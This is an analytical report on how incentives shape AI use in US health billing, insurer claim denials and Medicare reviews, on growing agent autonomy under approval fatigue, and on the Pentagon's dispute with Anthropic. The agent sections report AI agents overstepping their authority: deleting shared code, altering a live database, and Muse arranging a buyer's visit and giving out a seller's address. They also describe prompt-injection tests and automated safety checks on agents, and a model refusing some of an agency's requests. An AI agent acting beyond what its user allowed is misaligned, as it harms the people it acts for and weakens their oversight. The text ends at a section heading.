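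American hospitals and clinics turn notes into billing codes, and a more complicated patient brings a higher payment. An AI scribe may record conditions that a tired doctor would have left out, and separate AI coding tools search the record for others. Trilliant Health, a market research company, analysed six health systems that had announced they were using scribes, according to TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity, reimbursement*. Outpatient billing shifted towards more expensive codes at all six between 2018 and 2024, but the analysis did not establish that scribes caused the shift.

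The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents health insurers, estimates that more intensive hospital coding cost its companies $942 million from 2023 to 2025. More than 55,000 additional cases classified as complex accounted for about $653 million of this, or about $11,800 per case, according to Digital Trends' *There's another reason to scoff at AI*. The hospitals where coding grew fastest classified more bowel procedures as complex, although their use of intensive care, transfusions and repeat operations had not increased.

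The American Hospital Association replies that patients are older and sicker and that AI makes records more accurate. Companies that sell billing tools blame the billing system rather than AI, as LaPointe (2026) reports in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*. They have a point, since a system that pays more for each extra diagnosis will reward anyone who finds one. Unchanged treatment also does not prove that a diagnosis is false, because a patient may have mild anaemia that needs no treatment. Total spending cannot distinguish better records from inflated bills, so somebody independent would have to check the added diagnoses in a sample of patients' records.

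Hospitals gain financially in either case. *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026) cites a Peterson Health Technology Institute report which found that one health system using an AI scribe earned $1,004 more per clinician each month. If the scribe caused that increase, the health system would profit from any product costing less than $1,004 a month per clinician, even if it saved no time. If two scribes save equal time, a hospital watching its revenue will tend to renew the one that leads to higher billing. More expensive coding could then spread along with a product that clinicians like for other reasons.

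Among American hospitals that use predictive AI, the share using it for billing rose from 36% in 2023 to 61% in 2024, the largest increase for any use. Insurers pay the higher bills, so they have a reason to buy systems for refusing or shortening care.

### The nH Predict lawsuit

Medicare is the US federal health insurance programme for people over 65 and some people with disabilities. About half of its members choose Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide cover and can require approval before treatment. nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, compares a patient with records of about six million others to estimate how many days the patient will need care such as rehabilitation after a fracture.

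The family of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, is among those suing UnitedHealth. After he broke his leg and ankle in 2022, UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. Their lawsuit, filed in November 2023, alleges that UnitedHealth used an AI tool to override doctors, knowing that only about 0.2% of patients appealed and that those who did won about 90% of the time. UnitedHealth says the tool helps plan care and does not decide coverage.

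No trial has yet tested these allegations. In February 2025 the judge dismissed several claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of good faith continue. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, from a newsletter that campaigns against insurers' practices, also cites internal naviHealth documents. These set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the tool predicted, and staff who missed the target risked discipline. If staff worked to that target, a patient's stay would tend to match the prediction even when the prediction was wrong, and the tool would look accurate in the company's records.

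Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar case. Plaintiffs are suing Cigna over a different automated system, and on 30 October 2026 they asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million members (Hoff 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*).

The evidence about appeals in Medicare Advantage as a whole is firmer. In 2023 insurers refused 3.2 million requests for approval. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the refusals, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. Federal investigators found that when refusals of nursing facility stays were appealed, insurers reversed 97% of those naviHealth had processed. The overall reversal rate for these appeals was about 95%, so the 97% figure alone does not show that naviHealth was much worse than other reviewers.

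### What appeals leave out

People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so a reversal rate of 90% does not mean that 90% of all refusals were wrong. But a low number of appeals doesn't show that most refusals were right either.

An example with invented numbers shows how both misreadings can arise. An insurer uses a tool to review 10,000 requests for rehabilitation, each costing $10,000. The tool refuses 1,000 requests, of which 600 were for unnecessary care and 400 were for care the patient needed. Only 20 of the 400 wrongly refused patients (5%) appeal, and all of them win, while nobody else appeals.

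| | In the insurer's records | In fact |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 20 | 400 |
| Share of refusals that were wrong | 2% | 40% |
| Saving | $9.8 million | $6 million of unnecessary care and $3.8 million of needed care |

All the appeals succeed, although 60% of the refusals were right. The insurer's records include only 20 of the 400 errors. The other 380 patients may have paid for the care themselves or gone without it.

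Now suppose a rival tool refuses only the 600 unnecessary requests. It makes no mistakes but saves only $6 million, so an insurer comparing savings would keep the worse tool. Even if every wrongly refused patient appealed and won, the first tool would still save $6 million, and the rival's only financial advantage would be avoiding the cost of handling those appeals.

To make a wrong refusal unprofitable, there must be a penalty on top of paying for the care. Let c be the cost of the care, a the share of wrongly refused patients who appeal and win, and P the penalty for each overturned refusal. On average, a wrong refusal saves the insurer (1 − a)c and costs it aP, so it loses money only if

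P > c(1 − a)/a.

When 5% appeal, the penalty must exceed 19 times the cost of the care, or $190,000 in this example. At the 0.2% alleged in the UnitedHealth lawsuit, it would have to be nearly 500 times the cost. The formula ignores other losses, such as damage to the insurer's reputation or the expense of readmitting someone who went home too early. Insurers also employ doctors who may object to wrong refusals. But without such pressures, ordinary appeals do very little to discourage wrong refusals that few people contest.

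The insurer could learn much more by having independent doctors review a random sample of 100 of the 1,000 refusals, including those nobody had appealed. The doctors would expect to find about 40 errors, and their review would also show that the rival tool was better. The review would cost little compared with the savings, but an insurer that profits from the errors has little reason to pay for it.

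### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare, in which the government pays doctors and hospitals directly, has seldom required approval before treatment. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs it, began a six-year pilot, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model. One private company in each of six states (Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington) uses AI to help review 13 kinds of treatment.

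The government had a problem with waste. Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* cites figures from the health research organisation KFF showing that Medicare spent $10.3 billion in 2024 on skin substitutes, which cover wounds. The average payment per service had risen from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* quotes CMS's leader, Mehmet Oz, as saying that the reviews would protect patients from treatment that "some unscrupulous doctor wants to use on you".

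According to HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews* (2026), the companies earn a percentage of what Medicare saves, and CMS said it would penalise them for inappropriate decisions or high appeal rates. Only a licensed clinician can recommend refusing payment. CMS's actuary had warned about this arrangement, according to records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained by suing the agency. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used* reports that the companies could keep up to 25% of the saving from each refusal and therefore had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible".

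The formula above roughly indicates how large the penalties must be. A company that keeps a quarter of the saving gains less from each wrong refusal than an insurer that keeps all of it. In the illustrative example, a penalty above $47,500 for each overturned refusal would remove the profit. A penalty based on the appeal rate could backfire, because a company can lower that rate by making appeals more difficult instead of making fewer mistakes.

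In the first six months, use of the targeted treatments fell by about 20% compared with other states. Use of treatments outside the pilot did not change significantly, which suggests that the reviews caused the drop. But TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that the researchers could not tell how much of the missing care had been wasteful. Use falls both when a review stops fraud and when a patient gives up on a useful injection. Some doctors may also have stopped requesting treatments because the paperwork takes too long, and their patients would not be counted in the refusals or appeals.

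Patients and doctors have described long delays. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* reports that federal and company officials in Texas estimated that reviewers approved only 62% of requests on the first attempt. Some of the other requests may have lacked a document rather than a medical justification. In Oklahoma, a 65-year-old cattle farmer who drives two and a half hours each way for a spinal injection had to make an extra trip because he needed the new approval.

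People affected by WISeR have drawn politicians' attention, unlike most patients refused by insurers. CMS ordered Virtix Health, the company reviewing requests in Washington state, to correct its delays. In 2026 more than 60 members of Congress asked CMS to end the pilot by 31 December, and others introduced resolutions to repeal it (HEALTH CARE un-covered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program*). The pilot was still running in November, and CMS reportedly plans to extend the reviews to more urgent care, including some cancer treatment. The agency can cite a measured fall in the use of the treatments under review, and its critics rely mostly on individual stories and records from the first three months, but none of this evidence shows how many refusals were wrong.

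### Why systems end

In *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) identified 61 automated systems that governments in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States had paused or cancelled. The reasons included doubts about whether the systems worked, legal challenges, public protest and cost, and often several applied to the same system. In 2020, for example, a Dutch court stopped SyRI, which combined government records to look for welfare fraud, because the law behind it violated the right to private life.

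*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) analysed 40 cases in which organisations stopped developing or using an algorithm because of actual or possible harm. The campaigns tended to go through similar stages. Somebody discovered the harm, investigated its cause and publicised it, and the organisation decided to stop after some negotiation. Patients cannot begin this process if they don't know that an algorithm influenced a refusal, or if they assume that the refusal was an isolated mistake. It took journalists and lawyers to connect the individual refusals in the nH Predict case.

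Both studies probably overstate the importance of protest and lawsuits. Researchers can find a cancellation if a newspaper or court reported it, but most contracts that lapse because the software was dull or expensive go unreported. Systems that continue without scrutiny are even harder to study. Researchers also cannot say how likely a bad system is to end without knowing how many similar systems remained in use. The 61 cancellations could come from a few hundred systems or many thousands.

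Buyers can also stop using a system without cancelling it. STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory* reports that some hospitals turned off the Epic sepsis alerts and some doctors learned to ignore them. Turning off a tool that wastes nurses' time is beneficial selection, even if the hospital never formally decides that the model has failed. But this would not show up in a count of hospitals with the model installed.

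Published evidence can help better systems to spread too. A sepsis tool that began at Johns Hopkins University and competes with Epic's model received FDA clearance in May 2026. The university says the tool has reduced sepsis deaths by nearly 20% in dozens of hospitals, according to HealthDay's *FDA Approves AI Sepsis Tool That Detects Infection Hours Earlier Than Doctors* (2026), although this figure comes from the developers' side. In September, Bayesian Health (2026), which sells the tool, announced that Medicare had approved an additional payment to hospitals that use it. Epic's model is free to hospitals that use its records system, so a rival that costs money may need such a payment to compete, even if it saves many lives.

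## Coding and personal agents: how users come to grant more autonomy

Hospital staff who got too many false sepsis alerts learned to ignore them. People who use AI agents are also interrupted often, but they can usually turn the interruptions off. An agent is an AI system that can use tools to take actions such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. Its *permission settings* determine which actions it may take alone, which need a person's approval and which it may not take at all.

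Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked for permission before it changed a file or ran a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes other options for users who found this tiresome. They could confine the agent to a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little damage, but this takes work to set up and does not suit tasks that need the network. They could also approve some kinds of command in advance, or turn off permission requests altogether. Each choice produces a different variant of the product, even though the model is the same.

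### What an approval costs

A request for approval takes a few seconds to answer, and the agent waits until somebody does. The request is useful only if the agent is about to do something harmful and the user notices. Anthropic's log of its own incidents includes an agent that misread an instruction and deleted shared copies of code, and another that tried to alter a live database. But such actions are rare, and when a user stops one, nothing visible happens.

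Suppose a programmer gets 100 approval requests a day and spends five seconds on each. One request in 5,000 would do serious damage, and the programmer catches one in seven of those. The one-in-seven figure is close to the result of an experiment described below, and the other numbers are invented. The programmer spends about eight minutes a day on requests, meets a dangerous one every 50 working days on average, and stops one every 350, after nearly 49 hours of reviewing. That may be worthwhile if the command would have erased a customer database, but on almost all of those 350 days the programmer sees only the lost time.

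So users have a reason to reduce the number of permission requests, and little reason to increase it again until something goes wrong. Developers have a similar reason, because people complain about an agent that keeps stopping. In July 2025, Futurism's *OpenAI's New AI Agent Takes One Hour to Order Food* pointed out that users of ChatGPT Agent could not leave it unattended during an important task, because it asked permission before any consequential action. Users of its predecessor, Operator, had complained that it nagged them for help.

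### Anthropic's measurements

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the most detailed data, covering millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that customers built on Anthropic's models. Among people who had joined Claude Code since 19 September 2025, those with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

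Some of this rise may come from which users keep using the agent. The study appeared in February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day, and such heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start. The early figure is also hard to interpret because approving each action is the default, and a new user who does so may not have found the setting to change it yet.

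Anthropic also measured how long Claude Code worked in each turn before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median stayed near 45 seconds, but the cutoff for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from under 25 minutes in late September to 45 minutes in early January. The increase was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic concludes that better models were not the only cause. Users may have come to trust the agent more or given it bigger tasks, and the product had also improved. The longest turns became somewhat shorter from mid-January, as the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday projects to more limited tasks at work.

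Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when needed.

That is plausible for software, where a programmer can test the result and often undo it. But many of the interruptions had little to do with danger. In a sample of 500,000, users most often interrupted to supply technical context or corrections (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came from users who found Claude slow, stuck or excessive. Someone who approves every step also has less need to interrupt. An interruption can come too late if the action cannot be undone, although Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of actions by its customers' agents were irreversible.

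Comparable figures from rival companies are scarce. Anthropic cites a 2025 study by Sarkar, which found that experienced developers are more likely to accept code written by an agent. This fits the rise in automatic approval, but accepting finished code is a different decision from letting an agent run commands unsupervised.

### How approval fatigue changed the product

Approval fatigue means that people stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93% of permission requests. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they were willing to disagree when a question seemed worth reading.

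Many users had stopped answering permission requests. By June, about half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that approved commands in advance, and nearly all of these rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

To find out how well people review requests, Anthropic had an outside firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the firm replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command that would not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

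The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing at stake, so programmers protecting their own code might do better. Still, the decline within a session is hard to explain except by fatigue or a growing belief that nothing in the test mattered.

Anthropic responded with "auto mode", in which a second AI model checks risky actions and blocks those that look destructive or go beyond what the user asked for. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic released a preview on 24 March 2026 and opened auto mode to all users on 10 July, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). On 14 August auto mode became the default for new sessions on most subscription plans, and the company stopped charging those subscribers for the extra computation.

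Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than an employee wanted, its check missed 17%. Anthropic wrote at the time that auto mode was a big improvement for people who had turned off all checks, but "arguably a regression" for those who reviewed every action carefully. The new default applies to both groups, except for people who had already chosen their own setting.

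The company also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work could explain part of the gap.

In this case, the demand for fewer interruptions may have led to a safer product, because Anthropic measured missed dangers as well as convenience. If it had measured only output, it could have just removed the approval requests. Among its business customers, auto mode users submitted about 25% more code changes for review than others, but removing all checks might also have increased that number.

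OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar "Auto-review" mode. In a comparison that Anthropic paid for and published, Trajectory Labs hid malicious instructions in material that the agents would read. With Auto-review on, 5.83% of the attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 19.03% when it had full access. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. Despite Anthropic's role in the test, the improvement in its rival's product is further evidence that an automatic check is much better than none.

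### Agents that send email and spend money

People who don't write software face the same choice with personal agents. Meta launched Muse in September 2026, and OpenAI followed with Dots on 29 September. Both can work in the background, use a person's email and calendar, and shop online.

| | Muse | Dots |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Asks before some actions and takes "low-risk" ones alone | Built-in rules on when to act and when to ask |
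| Purchases | Approval every time | Approval every time, with a face or fingerprint check in ChatGPT Wallet |
| Email | Shows the message and waits for approval | Checks the action against the user's instructions, which can require approval |
| Changes users can make | Always ask, or give standing permission for tasks other than purchases | Allow an action, require approval for it or block it |

Engadget's *How to get started with Meta's new AI agent, Muse* recommends switching to "always ask", because the default relies on Meta's AI to judge which actions are low-risk. It adds that users can return to the default if there is too much friction. Meta expects people to grant wider access over time. Its vice-president Vishal Shah says in Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent* that users "have to get more and more comfortable with giving it access to more" for the agent to be as helpful as possible.

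Standing permission can cover decisions that the user never imagined. Matt Robb was selling a keyboard in Toronto and had allowed Muse to answer messages on Facebook Marketplace. In late September it arranged for a buyer to collect the keyboard without Robb's knowledge, according to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026). Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace* reports that Muse gave the buyer the address and wrote "Yep, I'm here!" while Robb was out. It is unclear from the messages why Muse treated the visit as approved. Robb found out because somebody came to the building, but he might never have noticed if an agent had only accepted too low a price.

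OpenAI's priorities have changed since its earlier agents. In 2025 it reported as a safety result that a new version of Operator asked for confirmation in 94% of the test cases where it should, up from 92%. On 2 December 2026, when OpenAI brought Dots to the $20-a-month Plus plan, its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* advertised that a dot was now "less likely to ask for permission you've already given", while still checking before important actions. This may be an improvement, since repeated questions waste time. But a dot must then judge whether an old permission covers a new action, and Muse apparently got that wrong in Robb's case. Mint's *OpenAI’s Dots can act on your behalf* reported that OpenAI's tests before release had found some moderately serious cases of dots exceeding their authority as permissions changed between tasks.

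Purchases are also likely to need fewer approvals. The Indian Express's *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop for you* reports that OpenAI plans to let users set spending limits and approve some purchases in advance. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just launched Dots* reports that the model behind Dots had a 3% rate of misaligned outcomes on deliberately difficult tasks, compared with 8% for an earlier model. OpenAI tested the model under the default confirmation policy, so the results may not hold for users who later loosen the settings.

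### Did autonomy cause the growth?

The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained* cites an estimate by the analytics firm Sensor Tower that Muse had about 2.8 million downloads in its first two weeks. Muse had more than 10 million users by mid-November. It has a free tier and works through WhatsApp, as TechRadar's *I tried Meta’s new Muse AI agent* notes, so many people could try it at no cost in an app they already had. Dots began on OpenAI's more expensive plans. It is now on by default for Enterprise customers, some of whom will have it only because no administrator turned it off.

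DoorDash and Uber have reported relatively few orders from agents, which may suggest that people did not adopt agents mainly to have them act alone. Shops also affect the number of orders, and Amazon blocked Muse soon after its release. However, Thibault Sottiaux, an OpenAI engineering lead, wrote in November that he was seeing more positive comments about how Dots takes the initiative, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents* (2026). He credited "many improvements", so the comments cannot be tied to fewer requests for permission.

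An A/B test could settle whether the frequency of an agent's permission requests affects how many users keep it. A company would give new users the same model, price and interface, but randomly assign them to an agent that asks before every action, one that asks before some, or one that asks only before purchases. It would compare how many people in each group were still using the agent after three months, along with refunds, complaints and actions that users had to undo. Anthropic's change of default offers a weaker comparison, because it reached most subscribers in August but left large business customers on the old default for a while. Those customers differ from the others in many ways, but a sudden change in retention among subscribers alone would be informative.

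### Learned trust or habituation

Users who grant more autonomy may have learned when an agent is reliable enough to have it. Within Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. One engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses auto mode for all his own coding but returns to manual review when Claude's work affects other teams, which suggests he has considered the stakes.

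They may also have got used to the risk, as the testers seem to have done within a single session. The overall approval rate cannot distinguish the two. Let p be the share of requests that are dangerous, d the share of dangerous requests a user refuses, and h the share of harmless ones they refuse. The share refused overall is

pd + (1 − p)h.

If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who refuses every dangerous request will have an approval rate only 0.1 percentage points lower than a user who refuses none of them but treats harmless requests the same way. An approval rate of 97% could therefore come from either user. A user who is learning refuses fewer harmless requests but still refuses most dangerous ones, while a user who is growing careless refuses fewer of both.

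To measure d over time, researchers would have to follow the same people for months and, with their consent, occasionally show them a fake dangerous request in their own projects. It would also help to know where these people grant autonomy, because someone who has learned should give an agent more freedom with a throwaway script than with a live payment system, while someone who has merely stopped worrying would probably use the same setting for both.

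Personal experience is a poor guide to rare accidents. If each session had a one in 1,000 chance of a serious accident, about 47% of users would get through 750 sessions without one and could come to believe that their settings were safe. Some of the users who had accidents would stop using the agent or tighten their settings, so accident-free users would be overrepresented among those who kept the loosest permissions. A company that sees a million such sessions would expect about 1,000 accidents. It could publish the accident rate for each permission setting, which would give users a much better basis for choosing one than their own record.

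## The Pentagon and Anthropic: a customer that rejects usage restrictions

In autumn 2025, the US Department of Defense wanted to remove limits in its contract with Anthropic and told the company that the military must be able to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous weapons and on mass surveillance of Americans. The department dropped Anthropic and declared it a supply chain risk.

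Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the dispute. She ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim, but neither side disputes most of the facts she relies on.

### From security clearance to blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Claude Gov's usage policy allowed some uses that the commercial policy did not, including offensive cyber operations, but prohibited the two uses that later caused the dispute. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do, and could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it.

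The Pentagon had checked both Anthropic and its models. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. The Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new model before approving it for use. The two restrictions were in force throughout, and the Pentagon identified no supply chain risk from Anthropic before March 2026. The tests covered security and the model's behaviour, so they could not have shown which contract terms the Pentagon would later demand.

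On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that no supplier would have a veto over the military. He said that if Anthropic did not accept the clause by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, which would treat Claude as a danger to national security. Alternatively, he might treat Claude as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply it without the restrictions.

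Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Anthropic received formal notices under two laws on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, emailed Amodei to say that the two sides were "very close".

### What the designation does

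A supply chain risk designation keeps a supplier's products out of sensitive government systems, even as part of another company's product. Its legal reach was much narrower than Hegseth announced. The Pentagon ordered its staff to remove all Anthropic products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Contractors can still use Claude in work for other customers, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic's Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*.

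That still creates a problem for a company that writes software for both the army and a bank. It must keep Claude out of the army project and be able to show this, and may find it simpler to use another model for everything. Before Lin suspended the measures challenged in her court on 26 March, many contractors were looking for ways to stop relying on Anthropic. One partner switched to a rival model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, which is not part of the military but was covered by Trump's order. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about being associated with it.

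Michael told reporters that about 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved to other suppliers by September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

### Two courts

On 27 August Lin struck down one of the two designations, along with the wider bans. The law behind that designation concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she found no reasonable basis for expecting this from Anthropic. She also found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it in public. She said the Pentagon was still free to choose its supplier.

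The other designation rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the designation two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the law does not require a bad motive. He had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" (RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label (MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*).

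The ban on using Claude in Pentagon work therefore remains. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the ruling extends a law aimed at hostile foreign actors to every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). By 20 November the court had not decided. Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) thought the court would probably grant the rehearing because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

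### What rival suppliers accepted

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. By 1 May, eight companies had agreed to supply AI for "lawful operational use" on classified networks, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026). They were OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and Reflection.

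OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes parts of the company's contract. Google's contract is classified, but press reports describe some of its terms.

| | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's published terms | Google's reported terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | All lawful uses, with two exceptions | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose |
| Autonomous weapons | No use in fully autonomous weapons | AI may not independently direct weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | "Should not be used" without appropriate human oversight |
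| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data | "Should not be used" for mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight |
| Supplier's control in use | None over a delivered Claude Gov model | Runs its own safety systems, in the cloud only | No veto, and must adjust safety settings on request |

OpenAI says it has the same two red lines as Anthropic, plus one on high-stakes automated decisions. But the weapons clause in its contract depends on rules that the government can change. If the Pentagon stopped requiring human control of some weapon, Anthropic's exception would still forbid using Claude in it, whereas OpenAI's clause, read literally, might not apply. OpenAI replies that its contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today. It also argues that a model running only in the cloud cannot power a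 fully autonomous weapon, which would need the model on the device.

Google got much of the contract wording it wanted from the Pentagon but has little power to enforce it. In mid-April it sought terms banning domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without human oversight, according to the OECD's *Google Negotiates Pentagon Deal for Gemini AI with Safeguards* (2026). The contract it signed later that month says the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" these purposes without appropriate oversight, The Next Web reports. But Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* cites a source who told The Information that Google has no veto over how the government uses its AI. Google must also change its safety settings and filters when the government asks, according to Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon*.

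### System, terms or supplier?

The Pentagon could have been choosing between AI models, contract terms or companies, but the evidence that it rejected Claude for its performance is weak. Anthropic's government customers had praised Claude outside the negotiations. The military also used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which cites CNBC. In September Michael said that military users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. But he was defending a decision the Pentagon had made six months earlier.

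Contract terms explain the decision better. Hegseth's January order applied to every AI supplier, and the companies that accepted it kept or gained work. Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was a risk because its terms of service ruled out things the Pentagon needed, including weapons development. But the terms Anthropic had offered ruled out only the two disputed uses.

The disagreement over contract terms does not fully explain why the Pentagon did more than end the contract. In his memo justifying the designation, Michael wrote that the risk had grown as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Government lawyers later said the Pentagon also feared that Anthropic might secretly alter its model regardless of the contract. Lin concluded from this that Anthropic could not have escaped punishment just by accepting the clause on 27 February. The appeals court disagreed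 about the motive, holding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential term, not for its views.

The Pentagon's treatment of OpenAI also suggests that trust in the supplier mattered. OpenAI runs and updates the safety systems around its model while the military uses it, so OpenAI has more technical control than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. If a supplier's technical control were the main problem, the Pentagon should have found OpenAI's arrangement harder to accept than Anthropic's. But OpenAI had agreed to the "all lawful purposes" clause, so officials may have expected the company to use its control only in ways the contract allowed.

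When the Pentagon excluded Anthropic as a company, it got rid of the unwanted terms but also lost Claude's abilities. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours of work on government systems. Much of the difference came from those systems, which did not let the official build agents or connect the AI to an inbox, so the comparison does not show that the replacement models were worse.

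### Who should decide on lawful uses?

The government's strongest argument is that if a supplier can forbid something the law allows, a private company is making a decision that belongs to public institutions. Voters elect the president, and Congress and the courts set limits on what the military may do. After the appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation, acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the Pentagon, "not a tech company".

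The Pentagon also had a practical concern that Claude might refuse tasks. Anthropic could not change the model after delivery, but it could train it beforehand to refuse certain tasks, and tests might not reveal every refusal. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version, found that Claude refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The majority on the appeals court thought it reasonable to worry that a defence system using Claude might "fail to engage" when needed.

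Military officials were also uneasy about how Anthropic might respond during an operation. Michael says that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders expected the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a limit. An Anthropic executive later asked a contractor about Claude's use in an overseas operation, which press reports identify as the capture of Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use. Anthropic said in a March statement that operational decisions belonged to the military and that the company's limits concerned only broad kinds of use.

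Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) says that current models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that using them this way would endanger American troops and civilians. Amodei also told the Pentagon that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If he is right, a promise to obey the law protects Americans less than it seems to. A developer's warnings should be taken seriously because it knows how its model tends to fail, but that is not a reason to give it the final say over military policy.

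Nobody disputes that the Pentagon could buy from someone else, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it do so. The argument for elected authority therefore supports ending the contract more easily than it supports the designation. The concern about hidden refusals could justify keeping Claude out of other contractors' military work, since the same model might fail there too, but that concern also applies to other suppliers. The government conceded in Lin's court that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the remaining difference was distrust of Anthropic.

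### Do large customers drive out restrictions?

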